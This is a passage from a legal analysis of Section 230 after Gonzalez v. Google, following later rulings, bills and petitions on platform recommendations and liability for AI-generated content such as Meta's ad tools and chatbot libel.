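The argument lasted more than two and a half hours, and in the transcript Hendrix published, nobody asked any of the three lawyers whether Section 230 protects the text a chatbot writes. The closest question was Gorsuch's to Blatt about residual content, which she answered without saying what that content might be.

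### What specialists heard

People on the same side of the case disagreed about Gorsuch's reading of (f)(4). Goldman (2023), in *Quick Debrief on the Gonzalez v. Google Oral Arguments*, listed it among the justices' "crazy interpretations" and thought it "would clearly collapse when pressed". But in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a signatory of the internet law scholars' brief for Google had called the argument from the definitions "key to the case" and credited Keller with pointing it out. Stewart had already challenged the reading, and his job site example is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks (f)(4) settles whether a service can be sued for its sorting. It is less of a difficulty for Blatt's more modest claim that sorting does not make a service the author.

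Goldman did not want the Court to write about AI. He wrote that anything its opinion said on the subject would be "disastrous", because the case did not require it and the justices would be speculating. He agreed with Gorsuch's third objection but put it more strongly, writing that algorithms "are never neutral and always discriminate". Techdirt's *Some Initial Thoughts On The Supreme Court Oral Arguments In Gonzalez* also called the talk of neutral algorithms nonsense, since the whole purpose of a recommendation algorithm is to put some things ahead of others.

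Goldman and Keller both expected the family to lose and worried about Google's concessions. Blatt, Google's lawyer, had endorsed most of *Henderson*, a recent decision of the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia. She read its test as whether the harm comes from third-party information. Schnapper, the family's lawyer, had praised the same decision in his opening. Goldman thought it would be disastrous if the Supreme Court adopted the *Henderson* test, and he feared that the justices might define "endorsement" very broadly. Keller was also surprised by some of the concessions, but she thought Google had been wise to bring examples of things Section 230 does not protect.

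She came away less nervous because the justices had asked careful questions and seemed aware of how much damage a bad ruling could do. Douek thought the difficulty of drawing a line had scared them. Barrett had asked Stewart whether the Court could just send *Gonzalez* back if the plaintiffs lost *Taamneh*, and he had said that was possible. Douek now thought the justices would most likely find no liability in *Taamneh* and leave Section 230 alone.

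## From the Court's decision to December 2026

The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* on May 18, 2023, in a three-page unsigned opinion that does not interpret Section 230. Its ruling the same day in the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, left the Gonzalez family with almost no viable claims.

### How Taamneh let the Court avoid the question

*Taamneh* began with an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of a man killed there sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, arguing that the companies had aided ISIS by letting it use their services. Justice Thomas, writing for all nine justices, held that a company aids and abets an attack only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong. The relatives had alleged that the platforms knew terrorists were among their users and failed to stop them. Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Law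 Review, that imposing liability for that would "run roughshod over the typical limits on tort liability".

The recommendations did not change the result, because the algorithms matched any kind of content with whoever was likely to view it. This neutrality helped the platforms under the Anti-Terrorism Act, where Stewart had told the justices it mattered, rather than under Section 230.

The Gonzalez family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, as Zehmer of the law firm Covington explained in a summary of the decision. The lawyers also had not asked the Court to review the Ninth Circuit's separate ruling on revenue sharing. The Court therefore declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint that seemed to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief" (quoted by the Free Speech Center).

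The Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for it to reconsider the complaint in light of *Taamneh*, which did not concern who creates content. Gorsuch had also suggested a remand, but he wanted the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the neutral tools test.

Gorsuch's remark about AI is not binding, because a justice's questions at argument are not law and the Court's opinion does not address the point. The neutral tools test also remains in effect. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Gonzalez* is no longer precedent, but *Dyroff* and *Roommates.com* still are, and trial judges in California continue to rely on them.

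### Two opinions Gorsuch joined

In July 2024, the Court refused to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc*. Thomas (2024) dissented from the refusal, and only Gorsuch joined him. A science teacher had groomed a 15-year-old boy for a sexual relationship, sending him explicit material on Snapchat, which deletes messages automatically. The boy sued the company for negligent design under Texas law, and the lower courts held that Section 230 barred his claims.

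Thomas wrote that lower courts had stretched a narrow provision into immunity for the platforms' own conduct. He said the Court had no chance to correct this in *Gonzalez*, because the claims would have failed anyway, and warned that "there is danger in delay". He also accused the platforms of describing their feeds as their own speech in First Amendment cases but denying that they are the speaker when sued. Reid, in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, called this reasoning confused and traced it to Gorsuch's exchange with Paul Clement, the lawyer for the trade group NetChoice, at another oral argument.

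The dissent fits Gorsuch's remarks in *Gonzalez* about generated content better than his remarks about (f)(4). He had assumed that a company is responsible for content it generates, and the dissent likewise supports holding companies responsible for their own conduct. But he had also read (f)(4) as protecting a service that picks and chooses content, which is most of what a newsfeed does, and the dissent plainly expresses suspicion of newsfeeds. The dissent calls only for the Court to consider the question, so Gorsuch may not have settled on an answer.

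The other opinion came a day earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority suggested that the First Amendment protects a curated feed such as Facebook's. Alito (2024) agreed only that the lower courts had to look at the laws again, and Thomas and Gorsuch joined his opinion. (The official report's correction note records that an earlier version left their names out of the opinion's opening line.)

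Alito argued that a compilation of other people's speech is itself protected speech only if the compiler uses it to express something, as a poetry anthology does but a neighborhood directory does not. He noted that many of the biggest platforms are starting to moderate with AI, and that even the people who build these systems do not really understand the decisions the systems make. "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?" he asked. He left the question open and warned that courts that rule too early on new technology may soon be embarrassed.

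Gorsuch could join Alito's opinion without contradicting what he had told Blatt, that algorithms can generate content just as people can. Alito was asking whether an AI's sorting of posts deserves constitutional protection. Gorsuch's remark to Blatt concerned Section 230, under which a company could be responsible for a sentence its software wrote even if nobody at the company meant anything by it.

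Neither opinion discusses machine-written text, and Thomas, at least, does not seem eager to take it up. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026) reported that he told a Texas audience in April that AI, like some defamation issues, should have been addressed with legislation.

### Bouck v. Meta and the AI that wrote the ads

In March 2026 a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California drew a distinction very close to Gorsuch's. *Bouck v. Meta* concerned a pump-and-dump scheme, in which swindlers promote a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded, who are left with the loss. The investors said they had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known business figures, including Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote a private investment group. According to Bloomberg Government's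 *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), the judge held that the investors had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools.

The tool at issue, Advantage+ Creative, takes an advertiser's message and produces variations on it. Judge Richard Seeborg gave the example of a user who wants an ad promising astronomical weekly returns. The tool generates a batch of ads that combine the user's language with other words, images and videos that it predicts will work. Seeborg accepted that Meta's software would never have produced the false claims without the scammers' prompting, but he wrote that this language "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

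Meta relied on *Carafano*, the case of the actress and the fake dating profile. Seeborg distinguished it because the investors alleged that Meta itself had generated some of the false statements. He found support in *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier case about scam ads, in which another judge had accepted that optimizing an ad's appearance to attract more clicks was enough of a contribution for Meta to lose protection. *Forrest* goes well beyond Gorsuch's distinction, because making an ad more eye-catching is very different from writing it.

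Seeborg's example does not quite prove his point. The scammer supplies the lie about returns, and the software supplies persuasive wording. Improving the wording alone, like rewriting a user's lie as a news story, probably does not count as a material contribution under *Roommates.com*. A material contribution would be much easier to find if the tool invented a track record for the fund or a quotation from O'Leary. Comparing the scammers' prompts with the finished ads would have shown what the tool added. Seeborg treated this as a factual dispute that he could not resolve from the complaint.

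Goldman offered a broader reading, under which Section 230 covers an AI's output only when it repeats material word for word from its index or from the user. Like Perault's reading but unlike Gorsuch's, this would leave even accurate AI summaries unprotected.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in fake endorsements, and the plaintiffs blamed Meta for amplifying the ads but did not claim that its AI had helped write them. Following *Dyroff*, Seeborg reasoned that the scammers alone had created the fraud and that Meta's tools for spreading it were "content neutral on their own". In *Bouck*, by contrast, Meta had allegedly gone beyond neutral tools by developing the ads.

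Together, the two rulings distinguish selecting content from generating it, as Gorsuch had. But Gorsuch rejected the neutral tools test, while Seeborg kept it and held that a tool that writes the ad is no longer merely neutral. The difference hardly matters to a company defending what its chatbot wrote, unless the company can show that its model treats every prompt in exactly the same way. That argument might still work under Seeborg's approach but would fail under Gorsuch's.

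Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that no employee had noticed anything suspicious because software had reviewed the ads. He answered that Meta had chosen to have software do the reviewing and could not then say it had no idea what was going on. Stewart had reasoned in much the same way when he attributed an AI's choice of videos to YouTube. Goldman thought Seeborg had dealt superficially with the hard question of when a company knows what its software has reviewed.

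### What Bouck settled

In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg ruled on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit before anyone produces evidence. At that stage a judge must take the complaint's allegations as true, so Seeborg did not find that Meta's AI had written anything false. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from Katten, a law firm that advises advertisers, says that the ruling binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

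On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed the suit under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars certain securities fraud class actions brought under state law. The investors had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped make the false statements. But a claim that a company's false statements led people to buy a stock is a securities claim, and the investors had brought theirs under state law. If they instead said the statements had not affected their purchases, their claims would fail for that reason. In July, another judge of the same court applied this reasoning to two similar suits over different stocks.

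The dismissal did not affect the March reasoning about AI, and other judges can still adopt it. They may get the chance, because Alphabet, Snap, TikTok and X all use generative AI in their advertising products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, written before the June ruling. The article also pointed to Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, which applies to whoever counts as the "maker" of a false statement. Goldman doubted that the *Bouck* investors would sue under that rule, because such claims are hard to plead.

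### Two chatbot cases that went around Section 230

The best-known libel suit over a chatbot ended without a ruling on Section 230. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a court complaint, and it replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The complaint did not mention Walters, and the accusation, like the invented restaurant inspection, had no source. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court.

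OpenAI won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes and what the journalist already knew about the case. The journalist soon realized the answer was false and never published it. The judge also found no proof that OpenAI was at fault and no damages that Walters could recover. The ruling suggests that AI companies can win some libel suits without Section 230, though this one would have been much harder to defend if the journalist had believed the answer and published it.

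Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company in a federal court in Florida, alleging among other things that its product was defective. The company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

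The company's lawyers may have left Section 230 out because it would have undercut their main argument, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. To use (c)(1), they would have had to say that those words came from someone else. Thomas had complained about platforms that try to claim both protections. A defendant's choice of arguments creates no precedent, so another company can still raise Section 230.

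### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried to do so in June 2023, four weeks after *Gonzalez*, with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection against civil claims and state criminal charges when the service's conduct involved using or providing generative AI. This would only have confirmed what Gorsuch assumed the law already was for an AI-generated poem or invented accusation. But the bill made no exception for digesting other people's content, so it would have changed the result for an AI summary of their reviews.

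Hawley asked the Senate to pass the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by unanimous consent that December. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. Unlike the earlier bill, it would create a right to sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

### Recommendations after Gonzalez

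Courts have divided over the question *Gonzalez* left unanswered. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, revived a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who attempted a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. Relying on *Moody*, the judges held that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which the statute does not protect. Gorsuch had raised a similar possibility with Schnapper about YouTube's "up next". *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, from the technology center of the think tank AEI, argues that this use of *Moody* endangers free speech. *Suddeth* shows that *Dyroff* still leads to the opposite result in California.

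In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit had a chance to reconsider whether Section 230 protects recommendations, in appeals arising from thousands of suits that accuse Meta of addicting young users. It dismissed the appeals without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) holds that the statute is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses on Section 230 at the outset must therefore usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The same rule applies to a company sued over its AI's output, so a ruling like the one in *Bouck* could take years to reach the appeals court.

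New York's highest court also left the main question open, in suits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports Section 230, had told the court that the issue on appeal was whether online services lose the protection of the statute and the First Amendment. Goldman (2026) explained that November, in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, that the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit failed because the gunman's planned killings were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable consequence of the platforms' design. The court upheld the dismissal of Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan on Section 230 grounds because the complaints never identified their supposedly addictive features. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, doubted that the old test of "traditional editorial functions" is very informative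 about what modern platforms do.

### The petitions to the Supreme Court

On May 18, 2026, three years after *Gonzalez*, the justices declined to hear *Doe v. X Corp.*, a suit over Twitter's delay in removing sexual videos of two boys. The docket for the Supreme Court's *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026) records no dissent. Justices often disagree with such refusals without saying so, and it takes four votes to hear a case, so the lack of a recorded dissent is poor evidence that Thomas or Gorsuch has changed his mind. X Corp. (2026) described the case as being about third-party content that a platform had been too slow to remove.

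Meta filed two petitions of its own that August. One challenges a Nevada Supreme Court decision that let the state sue over features that allegedly addict young users, because the claims target "the design of [applicants'] platforms rather than the content of posted videos" (quoted in Meta, 2026). The other challenges a similar loss in Massachusetts, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). In the Nevada petition, Meta (2026) asks whether (c)(1) bars claims over "editorial decisions about how to publish third-party content", and whether the First Amendment protects those decisions. The wording covers feeds and recommendations but not text that Meta's own AI writes.
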